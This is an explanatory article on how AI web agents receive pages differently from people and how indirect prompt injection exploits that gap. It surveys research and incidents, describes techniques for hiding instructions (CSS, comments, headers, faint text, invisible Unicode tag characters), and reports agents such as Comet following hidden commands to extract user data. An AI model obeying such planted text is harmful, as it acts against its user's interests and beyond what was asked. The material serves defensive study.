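# What AI agents read on the web that people never see, and how to secure them

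## What an AI agent receives when it opens a web address

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, letting it fetch information and take actions for a user. Many agents work on the web, where they look up prices, read documentation or fill in forms. The model has no network connection of its own, so the code around it, called the harness, requests a web address, converts whatever the server returns and passes the result to the model. The human view of an address is what a person would perceive after opening it in a browser, and the agent view is what the model receives. The two often match closely, but where they differ, an agent can act on text that its user never had a chance to read.

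In *The Browser Sensorium*, Grace Kind (2025) built a small test page that makes the difference easy to check. In September 2025, an ordinary browser showed only a "not found" message. ChatGPT's agent mode, which worked from pictures of the page, reported the same thing. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reported "Grace's Poetry Page" and a poem.

Both agents were right about what they had received. The server sent HTML, the markup language of web pages, with the poem in it. Kind had used CSS, the language that sets a page's appearance, to hide the poem, and JavaScript, the programming language that browsers run inside pages, to write "not found" in its place. ChatGPT received a picture of the page after these changes, while Claude Code received a copy from before them. According to *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), written a month later, the fetching tool converted the HTML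 to Markdown (plain text with light formatting marks), cut the result to 100 KB and gave it to a small, fast model, without applying CSS or running JavaScript at any step.

### From the address to the screen

MDN's *Populating the page* describes most of the fixed series of steps a browser follows to turn an address into a picture. The browser looks up the site's name to find the server, opens a connection and sends a request. The request includes headers, which are short labelled lines describing the client and what it will accept. An agent's headers can differ from a browser's. Claude Code's tool sends a header that lists Markdown as preferred over HTML, as Anthropic documents, so a server that holds both versions may send the agent a different document than it would send a browser.

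The server may reply with a redirect, which consists of a status code in the 300s and a Location header with another address. The browser then requests the new address, as W3C's *Technique SVR1* describes. A redirect can also carry a body, but http.dev's *HTTP Redirections* notes that clients discard it when they follow the redirect. Page authors can also write a redirect into the HTML or a script. Browsers follow these redirects, but curl, a widely used program for fetching addresses, does not, because it never parses HTML, as *Everything curl* explains. A browser and a simple fetcher can therefore open the same address and end up on different pages.

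Harnesses also differ in how they handle redirects. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested commercial search agents against servers they controlled, planting unguessable codes in the pages to see what each service had read. When a redirect never ended, OpenAI's fetcher followed one hop, Anthropic's followed nine, and xAI's made 57 to 77 hops in parallel requests. Claude Code's 2025 tool followed redirects within a site automatically but stopped at a redirect to another site, leaving the model to decide whether to request the new address.

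The final response also starts with a status code and headers, which can determine whether the model receives any content. Chen and colleagues served the same 2 KB file under five different content types. OpenAI's service answered from the file when the content type was HTML or plain text, but rejected it when the type was Markdown, XML or CSV. Anthropic's and xAI's services read the file under all five.

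The body, which is the document itself, arrives next. A text-fetching agent stops here and takes its copy, which the harness may shorten. xAI's fetcher downloaded pages of one and two megabytes in full, but its answers used only the first half megabyte. An agent that calls an API, an endpoint built for programs, also stops here, because the body is a data record and there is no page to draw.

After receiving the HTML, a browser parses it into the document object model (DOM), a tree in memory that holds every element, including those that will never appear on screen. It parses the CSS into a second tree. Scripts run and may add, rewrite or delete parts of the DOM. The browser also maintains an accessibility tree, a simplified version of the DOM for screen readers. It then combines the DOM and CSS trees into a render tree, which omits any element styled `display: none`. It calculates where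 each remaining element goes and paints the pixels. DOM-based and accessibility-tree agents copy from the browser's trees once the page has loaded, and screenshot-based agents capture the page after the browser paints it.

The content of Kind's page would differ at nearly every one of these points. The body contains only the poem. After the script has run, the DOM should contain both the poem and the "not found" message. The accessibility tree's contents depend on how Kind hid the text. `display: none` removes an element from the tree, but text moved off-screen stays in it, as W3C's *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree* illustrates with a pair of headings. Only the screenshot reliably shows what a person would see.

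### The forms a page can take

A page's representation is the form in which it reaches the model. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) groups web agents by the representation they use. OpenAI's Operator and the computer-use agents built on Claude and Gemini work mainly from screenshots, Browser Use from HTML and the DOM, and the WebSurfer component of Microsoft's AutoGen from the accessibility tree.

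| Representation | Where the harness takes its copy | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | Usually the response body, after conversion | Wording, headings and links, including text that CSS would hide | Layout, colour and pictures; text that scripts add; often the contents of script blocks |
| HTML | The body, or the DOM after scripts have run | Structure, attributes, comments and hidden text | The page's appearance; text that scripts add, if the copy comes from the body |
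| Accessibility tree | The browser, after scripts and styling | Roles, labels and text meant for screen readers, including off-screen text | Text under `display: none` or `aria-hidden`; most of the layout; controls drawn on a canvas |
| Screenshot | The browser, after painting | Layout, colour, pictures and the words inside them | Markup, text that CSS removes, anything beyond the current window |
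| Hybrid | Two or more of these points | Whatever any of its parts keeps | Only what all of its parts lose |
| JSON from an API | The response body | Every field the endpoint returns, displayed or not | The site's own choice of what to show and how |

Size explains much of the choice between HTML and the accessibility tree. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) gives the example of a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)", which takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only two lines of accessibility tree. However, *Read More, Think More* (2026) tested both forms on several models and found that the stronger ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1, completed more tasks with HTML, while weaker open models often did worse with it. A developer with a capable model therefore has a performance reason to choose HTML, the form that carries the most hidden material.

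The accessibility tree can include text that people can't see and omit content that they can. A heading moved thousands of pixels off the top of the screen remains in the tree. An element that CSS hides from everyone can still supply the label for a visible one, which puts its words in the tree. According to the University of Illinois' *Hiding Content Techniques*, text marked `aria-hidden` appears on the screen but not in the tree. Vardanyan adds that many sites never label their buttons properly, so the tree omits or scrambles controls that any visitor could find.

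Screenshots have their own gaps. Vardanyan found that models struggled to click the right day in a calendar whose cells were 24 pixels wide. An agent that relies only on screenshots must also scroll to find a button lower down the page, while a DOM-based agent may have that button in its input from the beginning, as Kang and colleagues point out. But an agent without screenshots has little to work with in Google Sheets or Figma. Both draw much of their content on a canvas, a blank area that scripts paint on directly, so the individual cells and shapes never appear in the DOM or the accessibility tree.

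*TimeWarp* (2026) shows an early Wikipedia home page in all three browser forms. In the HTML, the title is a link inside a heading, wrapped in numbered tags and attributes. The accessibility tree lists the heading on one line and the link on another. The screenshot shows the title in large type at the top of a mostly white page, but doesn't show where the link leads.

Vardanyan's own agent combines accessibility trees with occasional screenshots and solved about 85% of the WebGames benchmark, compared with roughly 50% for earlier browser agents. Kind argues for a combination because an agent with both the HTML and the picture could notice text that appears in only one and treat it as a warning. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) observes that the extra channel also gives an attacker another way in.

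The same product can use different representations of a page. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* lists a visual browser, a text-based browser, a terminal and direct API access as tools available to one agent. Kind's result for ChatGPT therefore applies to a visit through the visual browser. If the agent had used the text-based browser, it might well have returned the poem.

### What people see and agents miss

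An agent can also miss content that people see, because a harness that runs no scripts doesn't receive what scripts add to the page. To test this, Chen and colleagues placed codes in ordinary HTML text, in scrambled form inside scripts, and in two kinds of data block. The OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI services returned only the codes in ordinary text, and none of their fetchers requested the separate script file. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation confirms that its service has this limit.

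The result for the data blocks is more surprising, because their codes were readable text in the HTML. One was a JSON-LD block, a machine-readable description that many sites embed for search engines and that browsers never display. Chen and colleagues infer that the fetchers delete the contents of script tags, which hold such blocks, before the model gets the page. If so, in late 2026 the models in these three services did not receive text in script tags, an obvious place to put text meant only for machines. An agent that receives raw HTML would still read it.

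*Every Ad On My Network Was Invisible To Agents* (Kin Lane, 2026) describes the same gap on a live business. Lane runs API Evangelist and a group of related sites, with an advertising network of 220 text advertisements. Each page holds an empty container, and a short script fills it with an advertisement once the page has loaded in a browser. Lane requested one of the home pages under the name of ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, and received the same 72,808 bytes that Chrome gets. Chrome would then run the script and show an advertisement, but a client that ran no scripts would get only the empty container.

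The matching bytes show that the server did not treat the crawler differently. Some sites do detect agents and serve them different content, as *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) documents. Lane's setup is not unusual. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes automated advertising in general as empty placeholders and auction code until a browser runs the page. An attacker who buys such advertisements cannot use them to reach an agent that does not run scripts, but that agent would also miss a correction or warning that the site adds by script.

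The amount of content an agent misses varies greatly from page to page. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) fetched several thousand pages in October 2026, once with a simple client and once with a full browser. Of the pages that returned status 200, the code for success, 20.9% gave the simple client an empty application frame, bot check, block page or error message instead of usable main content. That figure comes from automatic labels and is probably somewhat high, since a closer review of one subset lowered the estimate there from 25.5% to 20.0%. When both clients did get content, the simple one typically kept 98.5% of the sentences and numbers.

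Running a browser for every fetch would close much of this gap, but it would be slower. Zhang's browser took a median of 19.7 seconds per page, compared with 1.6 seconds for the simple client. The browser also failed on 6.5% of the pages that the simple client had read successfully, sometimes because a site blocked it or covered the page with a consent notice.

### The agent loop and the context window

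A page's content matters more to an agent than to a search index because the agent acts on it. Shapira and colleagues describe a cycle in which the harness gathers content from the current page and sends it to the model with the user's task. The model replies with an instruction, such as clicking a button, and the harness carries it out. The page changes, the harness takes a new copy, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or something stops it.

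A model can process only a limited amount of input at once. This limit is called its context window and is measured in tokens, which are short pieces of text. Anthropic estimates that an average 10 KB web page takes about 2,500 tokens and a 500 KB research paper about 125,000. The window must also hold the developer's instructions, the user's request and a record of earlier steps, so harnesses truncate long pages, compress old ones or filter out irrelevant passages. In the current version of Claude Code, the main model does not receive most pages in full. It submits a question about the page to a separate model call, which still receives the page author's text and returns an answer.

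The model receives all of this as the same kind of input. Indirect prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in material an agent will read, to change what the agent does. The user has asked for something harmless and may never learn of the instructions, whereas in direct prompt injection the person typing to the model supplies them. The attacker needs no access to the user's computer or to the harness. Shapira and colleagues planted visible instructions in places such as comments and advertisements, and several of the four agents they tested followed them. Hiding the text prevents people from seeing it on the page. Whether it still reaches the model depends on how the page is represented, though *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found no significant change in one model's compliance when screenshots accompanied the accessibility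 tree. Security engineers call all such material untrusted content, meaning anything the agent reads that neither its user nor its developer wrote or vouched for, which includes nearly every page on the open web.

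## Why human perception filters the web and an agent's input does not

A user who wants to check an agent's work might open the pages it visited and look for anything suspicious. An argument with five premises explains why that check can fail:

1. An agent reads a representation of the page, not the display.
2. Human limits discard much of what a server delivers.
3. Representations keep some of what those limits discard.
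4. Outsiders can write in the parts of a page that people do not perceive.
5. A model may act on what it reads there.

Therefore, a user cannot vouch for what the agent read by looking at the page.

The conclusion follows from the first three premises and would hold even on a web without attackers. The other two explain why the conclusion matters for security. When Claude Code read Kind's test page, it returned a poem that visitors could not see, which demonstrates the first premise for agents that read text. Testing the other premises requires evidence about people as well as software.

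### Comparing the two views

A person and an agent can see different content at the same address. Claude Code received Kind's poem, which human visitors did not see. People saw the advertisements on Lane's network, but agents whose clients ran no scripts did not. Zhang's comparison of a simple client with a full browser suggests that people and agents both see most of an ordinary article.

A contains everything the model receives, including text it then ignores, so a developer can record A exactly by logging the model's input. H contains what a person perceives, which varies with the person, the device and how closely the person is looking, so a developer can only estimate it.

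*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) compared 29 people and five agents doing shopping tasks on the same live pages. The study added dark patterns, which are interface designs that manipulate people into choices they did not intend, to 55 consumer websites. Three of the agents ran on Browser Use, which supplies HTML elements along with screenshots, and they avoided pop-up advertisements 93% to 100% of the time. People avoided them 86% of the time, and the two agents that had only screenshots did so 66% of the time. One pop-up on ups.com had a close button that was hard to see, and Guo and colleagues think the HTML helped because it listed that button like any other.

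Disguised advertisements gave a different result. On starbucks.com, a fake button had a small "Advertisement" label above it. Browser Use drew a box around the button and left the label outside. With Gemini and Claude as its models, it avoided disguised advertisements only 45% to 47% of the time, compared with 60% for people and 84% for the screenshot-only agents. The label was still in the screenshot, and therefore in A, but the models seem to have relied on the boxed elements. These explanations come from reading the agents' logs. After correction for multiple comparisons, no difference between any two participants, human or agent, on a single dark pattern was statistically significant.

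### Contrast, size, position, time and encoding

Of the limits on what people can see, low contrast is the easiest to calculate. W3C, the web's main standards organisation, defines the contrast ratio between text and background as (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05), where L1 is the relative luminance, or brightness, of the lighter colour and L2 that of the darker one. Black on white has a ratio of 21, the maximum. The accessibility minimum for ordinary text is 4.5.

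Take light blue text, #ADD8E6, on a yellow background, #FFFF00. The first code stands for a red value of 173, a green value of 216 and a blue value of 230, each out of 255. W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition* gives the conversion: divide each value by 255, add 0.055, divide by 1.055 and raise the result to the power of 2.4. (Very dark values follow a simpler rule.) For light blue, this gives 0.418 for red, 0.687 for green and 0.791 for blue. The luminance is a weighted sum of the three:

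L = 0.2126 × 0.418 + 0.7152 × 0.687 + 0.0722 × 0.791 = 0.637

Yellow has full red, full green and no blue, so its luminance is 0.2126 + 0.7152 = 0.928. The contrast ratio is therefore (0.928 + 0.05) / (0.637 + 0.05), or about 1.42, which is less than a third of the minimum.

Text like this is hard to read, especially when it is small. But the formula measures only brightness, and many people could still tell the letters from the background by their colour. Contrast makes no difference to an agent that reads extracted text, because the conversion drops the colours and keeps the characters.

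Small size also hides content from people but not from agents. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Differently*, built Android apps containing transparent controls about 1.3 millimetres across, each with a text description attached. A person would be unlikely to notice one, but an agent that works from the app's accessibility data receives the whole description. Position can have the same effect, since text beyond the edge of the window stays in the HTML, and on some phones the front camera covers part of what an app draws.

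People also see a page only while they have it open, so a program that fetches it every few minutes can collect text that was added and removed between a user's visits. Browsers download some text that they never display on the page, including HTML comments and most metadata. Even when Base64 appears on the screen, few people can read this encoding, which turns data into a string of letters and digits, but many models can decode short strings of it.

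### Attention and fine print

Attention, by contrast, filters out text that is on the screen and that the user could read. Several of Guo and colleagues' participants said that they dismissed pop-ups by reflex or after a glance. An agent's harness has no such filter, so if a privacy policy is in the representation and fits in the context window, the model receives all of it.

In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an attacker exploits this. They took 39 tasks, such as finding a flight booking, on 19 real websites and made six altered versions of each, for 234 pages in all. In the version they call fine-print injection, a long privacy policy popped up before the task was complete. One of its clauses was an instruction to visit another page and enter personal information the task did not need. Six agents attempted every page, and 39 people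 attempted six pages each.

| Participant | Fine-print attack succeeded | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 17.9% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.0% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.0% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.4% | 87.2% |
| People | 89.7% | 100% |

People did worse than every agent, but they failed differently. An agent failed by carrying out the instruction in the policy, while a person failed by accepting the policy and then entering inappropriate information when prompted. Of the 39 people, 38 accepted the policy and 35 also gave up the information. Chen, Ma and colleagues conclude that agents failed because they processed the fine print without judging it, and people because they did not pay attention to it. That is plausible, but they did not measure reading directly, and they acknowledge that they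 could not confirm how attentive the participants were. The participants also used a fictional person's details, so a careless answer had no consequences for them. Operator's failure rate was low partly because it stopped or asked for confirmation whenever it met sensitive data, which is also why it finished fewer than half of the tasks.

The agents date from early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. It is also unclear what input the agents received. Chen, Ma and colleagues describe all six as screenshot-based, but five ran on Browser Use. Guo and colleagues inspected its source code and found that it also supplies parsed HTML elements. Those five may have read the policy as text, so the results are not good evidence that an agent limited to screenshots would read a policy that closely.

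Another of the six attacks switched on a paid subscription by default. Agents left it on in 74% to 100% of tasks. The paper gives two failure rates for people, 35.9% in its text and 76.9% in its table. A poster version by Chen, Zhang and colleagues also gives 76.9%. People did much better than agents if the lower figure is right, but only as well as Operator if the higher one is. Guo and colleagues' participants failed to avoid preselected options 56% of the time, compared with 63% to 87% for the agents, which suggests that people have a modest advantage at most.

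Other studies disagree about how people and agents compare when both can see the manipulation. Guo and colleagues found no detectable overall difference: people avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns, and the agents between 62.4% and 68.3%. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) found a large difference on 600 generated tasks, where dark patterns worked on 60% to 79% of agent attempts but only 31% of human ones. One reason may be that their pipeline let an agent try each page and then made the dark pattern harder, which would favour designs that catch agents. But this can't fully explain the gap, which was nearly as wide on 100 tasks saved from live sites (55% to 71% for agents and 33% for people). Guo and colleagues' results may also not apply to people in general, because their participants were mostly young, well educated and used to shopping online.

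The conclusion about users does not depend on who is right, because agents could be exactly as gullible as people and still take in paragraphs that their users skipped. But the conclusion is weaker for fine print. A suspicious user can go back and read a privacy policy, though hardly anyone will, but could not have found Kind's poem by reading the screen, however carefully.

### Whether screenshots give agents human limits

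An agent that works from screenshots receives no markup or off-screen text, but its screenshots can still contain differences too faint for human eyes. This is because a screenshot is a grid of numbers that the software copies before any light leaves the display.

Li and colleagues tested this with mobile apps. They wrote misleading messages in a colour that differed from the background by only 12 levels out of 255. On a white page, grey text that faint would have a contrast ratio of about 1.11. They also placed a decoy button where the front camera would partly cover it. They showed screenshots to 186 people and had nine more use an app on their own phones, and none of the 195 noticed the text. When the questionnaire group was told where to look, 37.1% still couldn't see it, and 35.5% couldn't see it even at six times magnification.

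AppAgent, an agent that receives only screenshots, pressed the decoy button in 56% to 84% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of task. The button was harmless, so these rates measure misdirection, not damage. The attacker in this test also published the whole app, and so had more control than someone who posts a comment on a website. Still, the result shows that a screenshot can contain text that an agent can read but its user would not see. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026) describes a similar attack with an overlay at 3% opacity, below the roughly 5% at which people typically begin to detect text.

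Models also have limits, and some of these help protect the user. Harnesses truncate long pages, and many shrink images before the model receives them. Li and colleagues noticed that small models such as Gemma 4 E4B often ignored the faint text, perhaps because downscaling had blurred it, and they suggest blurring or shrinking screenshots as a defence. But a model that misses the attack may also miss most of what it needs. With the same small model, AppAgent completed only 4.2% of ordinary tasks. Truncation protects even less, since an attacker can put the text near the top of the page.

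These limits make A smaller but don't place it inside H. They can also remove content that a person would rely on. *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (2025) tested people on harmful words disguised in pictures, which vision-language models often misread. Without any hint, people judged 64% to 89% of the posts correctly. Once they knew to look for hidden words, they found them at least 95% of the time. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) reports that vision-language models read only one of two overlapping layers of text when people can read both. If one layer were a warning, the user could see it and reasonably assume that the agent had taken it into account.

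### Source code and screen readers

A determined user can find hidden text by viewing a page's source code, which every desktop browser can show. This would have exposed Kind's poem at once, and researchers find much hidden text this way. It is less help to someone who has just delegated a task, because the source of a single page can run to tens of thousands of characters and an agent may open dozens of pages. More importantly, the browser shows the source that the server sent to it, which may differ from what the agent's harness received and converted. To see A, the user needs a record of the model's input from the harness itself.

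H also differs between users. Screen readers read out image descriptions, off-screen headings and button labels that sighted users never see, so a blind user might hear a planted instruction that a sighted user would miss. Site authors include such text for good reasons, so text that doesn't appear on the screen is not in itself a sign of an attack.

W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025) records a discussion of the same problem in November 2025. One participant argued that agents should never be shown something different from what the human sees, because otherwise nobody could diagnose an attack. Another replied that some users already see different things from others, and gave image descriptions as an example. The second participant had also pointed out that a shop could show people the real price and give agents a transparent button that buys at a higher one. Removing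 everything invisible would stop that shop, but it would also remove the descriptions that some agents use to identify buttons and pictures.

### Who can write there, and whether models obey

Almost anyone can put text on the web, but hiding it usually requires control of the page's code. Chen, Ma and colleagues consider attackers who build a phishing site, break into a legitimate one, or post reviews and comments. The first two control the code and can hide whatever they like. A reviewer usually controls only the words, since most sites strip out markup and apply their own styles. A malicious review therefore tends to end up in both H and A, so on a well-run site an outsider relies more on users not scrolling down to the text than on hiding it. The fourth premise is strongest for sites that are themselves hostile or compromised.

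The results above show that many models acted on such text, at rates that varied widely with the agent and the attack. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the only model that Li and colleagues tested at several reasoning levels, was more vulnerable when it reasoned more. The share of supported tasks in which it pressed the decoy rose from 43.3% at the minimal level to 79.1% at the high level. Li and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning gives the model more chances to treat the planted message as relevant evidence. Cuvin and colleagues also found that dark patterns worked better on larger models and on models that reasoned for longer.

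### Google DeepMind's "AI Agent Traps"

*AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most prominent statement of the gap between H and A. It defines an "agent trap" as content engineered to misdirect or exploit an agent that reads it, and sorts these traps into six classes by the part of the system they target. The last column of the table below applies the distinction between H and A to each class.

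| Class | Target | Example | Does it need text outside H? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Instructions in an HTML comment | Yes, in nearly every form |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Authoritative or emotional wording that biases a summary | No |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False statements in a document store that the agent searches | No |
| Behavioural control | Action | An email that makes the agent send private data to the attacker | No, though hiding the text may help |
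| Systemic | Many agents at once | A false headline that makes trading agents sell together | No |
| Human-in-the-loop | The person supervising | Output that wears down a reviewer until they approve it | No |

Only content injection exploits the difference between what software parses and what people see. A harness that gave the agent exactly what a person sees would block most content injection but leave the other five classes largely untouched. In human-in-the-loop traps, the user can be the target as well as the person who fails to notice the attack.

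Franklin and colleagues ran no experiments for the paper. They contribute a classification and cite other researchers' measurements. For example, Verma and Yadav put instructions in HTML elements across a set of 280 static pages and changed 15% to 29% of the resulting summaries, depending on the model. In WASP, a benchmark they also cite, simple injected instructions partly diverted agents in up to 86% of scenarios. Franklin and colleagues note that attackers achieved their full goal far less often, so the figure does not mean that attackers take over 86% of agents, though news coverage could easily report it that way.

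The evidence is also uneven across the six classes. The paper counts some content injection attacks among the better-understood threats, but describes the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes as more theoretical. It calls one systemic trap, which splits an instruction into harmless-looking pieces across several sources, more hypothetical still. The paper is more cautious than Franklin, who wrote in a post quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI* that "every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks."

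## Text and images hidden from people but readable by agents

Most content injection depends on putting something on a page that people will not notice. The four main methods are styling ordinary text so that it doesn't show, writing in parts of the markup that browsers never display, using characters with no visible shape, and putting words into a picture. Developers need to tell these apart because each representation of a page passes content hidden by some methods to the model and drops content hidden by others.

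| How the author hides it | Extracted text | HTML | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Styling that removes text, such as `display: none` | Usually kept | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| Tiny, colour-matched, off-screen or covered text | Usually kept | Kept | Kept, unless marked `aria-hidden` | Mostly dropped, though faint text can survive |
| Comments and metadata | Mostly dropped | Kept, unless the harness removes them | Dropped | Dropped |
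| Invisible characters | Kept, unless the harness removes them | Kept, unless the harness removes them | Usually kept | Dropped |
| Words inside an image | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Kept |

Text hidden with styling can make up much of what a model receives. ReversingLabs describes a test in which the security company Forcepoint sent an email containing white text with a font size of zero. The summarising service received 1,009 characters, of which the email displayed only 537.

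Hiding text with CSS usually requires control of the page's code, but some sites let any commenter hide text. In *Agentic Browser Security*, researchers at the browser company Brave put instructions in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until the reader clicks it. They then asked Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI assistant, to summarise the page. Comet read the hidden instructions and followed them, first opening the user's account page to extract an email address.

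Invisible characters are part of the text itself, so they can also appear in formats without styling, such as source code files and JSON from an API. Words inside an image reach only models that receive the image, either in a screenshot or as a separate file.

### How often people hide instructions on the web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count so far of prompt injections on the web. The researchers searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, most of them different ways of telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions. They added 3,346 matching results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines that scan internet addresses directly. Many of the 31,206 matches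 came from pages that only discussed prompt injection, such as tutorials. Removing these left 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages across 2,042 hosts.

These injections are rare, though Khodayari and colleagues call them widespread. They appeared at about eight of every million Common Crawl addresses searched, for a total of 9,676 pages on 285 hosts. The Censys and Shodan results can't be used to estimate a rate, because the researchers found them by searching for the phrases. Most of the injections follow a few templates, with 54 accounting for 95% of them, and a single host had 2,180.

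HTTP response headers carried 7,887 of the injections, or 51%. Most of these were in made-up fields named X-AI or X-LLM. Ordinary HTML elements carried 4,608 (30%), structured data 1,996 (13%), comments 675 (4%) and page metadata 221 (1%). Browsers display only the ordinary elements, so 70% of the injections were in places that visitors never see, however the author styled the page.

Many agents would not receive those either. Claude Code's 2025 fetching tool, for example, converted the body of a page and did not pass on its headers. (A section below covers later scans of headers.) Most of the structured data was JSON-LD, which the OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI services appear to delete along with other script blocks.

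The researchers loaded the pages in Chrome in January 2026 to check whether people could see the other 30%. Styling hid 2,703 of these injections, and 236 were visible. For the rest, the page would not load or the injection was gone. Adding the 2,703 to the injections in places that aren't displayed gives the study's headline figure of 87% non-visible.

The 87% figure depends on how the study defines "hidden". It counts text as hidden if its contrast ratio with the background is below 4.5, the accessibility minimum. Most people can easily read text just below that threshold, such as mid-grey (#777777) on white, which has a ratio of 4.48. Low contrast was the most common technique, with 2,397 cases. The study also counts 1,802 cases of text outside the visible window, which may include ordinary text that a visitor could reach by scrolling. That would help explain why 69% of the "visible" injections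 were at the top left of the page and almost none were in footers.

These definitions probably don't change the result much. The injections hidden by styling averaged more than three techniques each, so many of those that failed the contrast test were probably also tiny or covered. Even if all of them were readable, the 70% in places that aren't displayed would still be hidden.

### Who writes the instructions, and why

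Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by apparent purpose. Some fit more than one category, so the numbers add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers or repeat something endlessly |
| Protect data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not reuse personal details or copyrighted text |
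| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a particular word in a reply or form |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Do some unrelated task |
| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Praise a product, cite a source or write a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt or other secrets |

Only 13 injections were attempts to steal data. Another 157 contained destructive commands, such as one to delete a database, and 48 promoted a job candidate to hiring software. Most of the rest look like attempts by site owners to annoy, detect or keep out the programs that copy their pages. The study classifies disruption as offensive, but a site owner who asks for random numbers may only want to spoil a scraper's output.

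Site operators wrote about 80% of the injections. Most of the others were in material that platforms host for third parties, such as job advertisements, and only 1.4% were in comments and similar user contributions. However, Common Crawl contains little from social media feeds or pages behind a login, so the study probably undercounts injections by users.

Many of the injections had been online for months. The researchers looked up the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of websites. Of the pages with an archived copy, 93.1% had an injection three months before the October 2025 crawl, 77.3% had one six months before, and 65.8% had one a year before.

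These percentages measure how old the injections were, not how long a new one lasts. The study started with pages that still had an injection in October 2025, so it missed any removed before then. In the visibility check, about 34% of the injections in ordinary HTML elements had disappeared by January 2026, often because a job listing had closed or a form had changed.

### Whether models followed them

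Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether these injections work. They picked 100 different injections at random, each with a page that contained it, and asked 13 models to summarise every page in four representations, for a total of 5,200 runs. The plain text was the page with its HTML stripped out, and the raw response was everything the server sent, including headers. The snapshot was a structured text outline of the rendered page, similar to an accessibility tree. They checked each answer by hand to see whether the model had followed the injection. The last column below shows their results recalculated without the runs that failed.

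| Representation | Model followed the injection | Run failed | Followed, excluding failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

The researchers attribute this to the conversion of the page into plain text, which removes the clues that something was hidden. Suppose a page about a hotel has a sentence in one-pixel white type between two paragraphs. A model that receives the HTML also gets the sentence's style rule, and can tell that visitors weren't meant to read it. In the plain text version, the sentence looks like any other line in the description of the hotel.

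The failed runs make this harder to judge. HTML and raw responses are much longer than plain text, and some pages did not fit in a model's context window. When a model produces no answer, it has neither followed nor resisted the injection. Excluding the failures leaves a large gap between plain text and HTML, as the last column shows. This adjustment is imperfect because small models failed most often on long inputs and were also the most likely to obey. They followed 8.0% of the injections in plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups.

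Every representation's rate is out of the same 100 injections, including any that were removed before the model read the page. Plain text omits comments, attributes and headers, so its rate would be higher if it covered only the pages where the injection survived. A snapshot leaves out text under `display: none`, so its low rate may partly reflect text the model never received. The comparison between plain text and HTML is the most informative, because HTML contains nearly everything that plain text does and models still obeyed less often. However, the length of the HTML may have diluted the injection.

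Larger models did better but still followed some injections. Closed-source models followed 0.6% of the injections overall and explicitly pointed one out in 25.1% of runs. In six runs across the study, a model warned about the injection and then followed it.

Keyword search limits what the study can show about attacks in general, because it finds blunt commands but misses subtle ones and false information that contains no command. It would presumably also miss instructions in other languages, in images or in invisible characters. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections tried to replace the model's task outright, but most of their search phrases describe exactly that. Their total is best read as a minimum, and the low compliance rates apply to crude injections that modern models have had many chances to learn about.

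The task also matters, because a model that is only summarising a page can do little more than write a bad summary, while an agent can send messages and run programs. Future Humanism, a blog, reports on a study by Marcus Graves that tested whether five leading models would follow instructions written in invisible characters. The models complied 0.1% to 16.9% of the time without tools, and up to 71.2% of the time with them. Tools may have raised the rate because models can run code to decode the characters. These rates are for a different kind of injection, so they don't show how often agents with tools would follow the instructions in Khodayari and colleagues' examples.

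### Invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes the Tags block, whose characters copy the ordinary keyboard characters but have no visible shape. Capital A, for example, is U+0041, and its invisible copy is U+E0041. The standard's designers meant these characters for labelling a text's language, a use that is now largely obsolete. A program can turn a string of them back into ordinary letters by subtracting the same amount from each number, and some language models can read the invisible characters directly.

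Microsoft (2026) found one common legitimate use of tag characters, which are invisible copies of ordinary characters, in the flag emoji for Wales, England and Scotland. The Welsh flag, for example, is encoded as a plain black flag followed by the tag characters for "gbwls" and an end marker. Microsoft's first detector flagged every email containing tag characters, so it kept catching these three flags.

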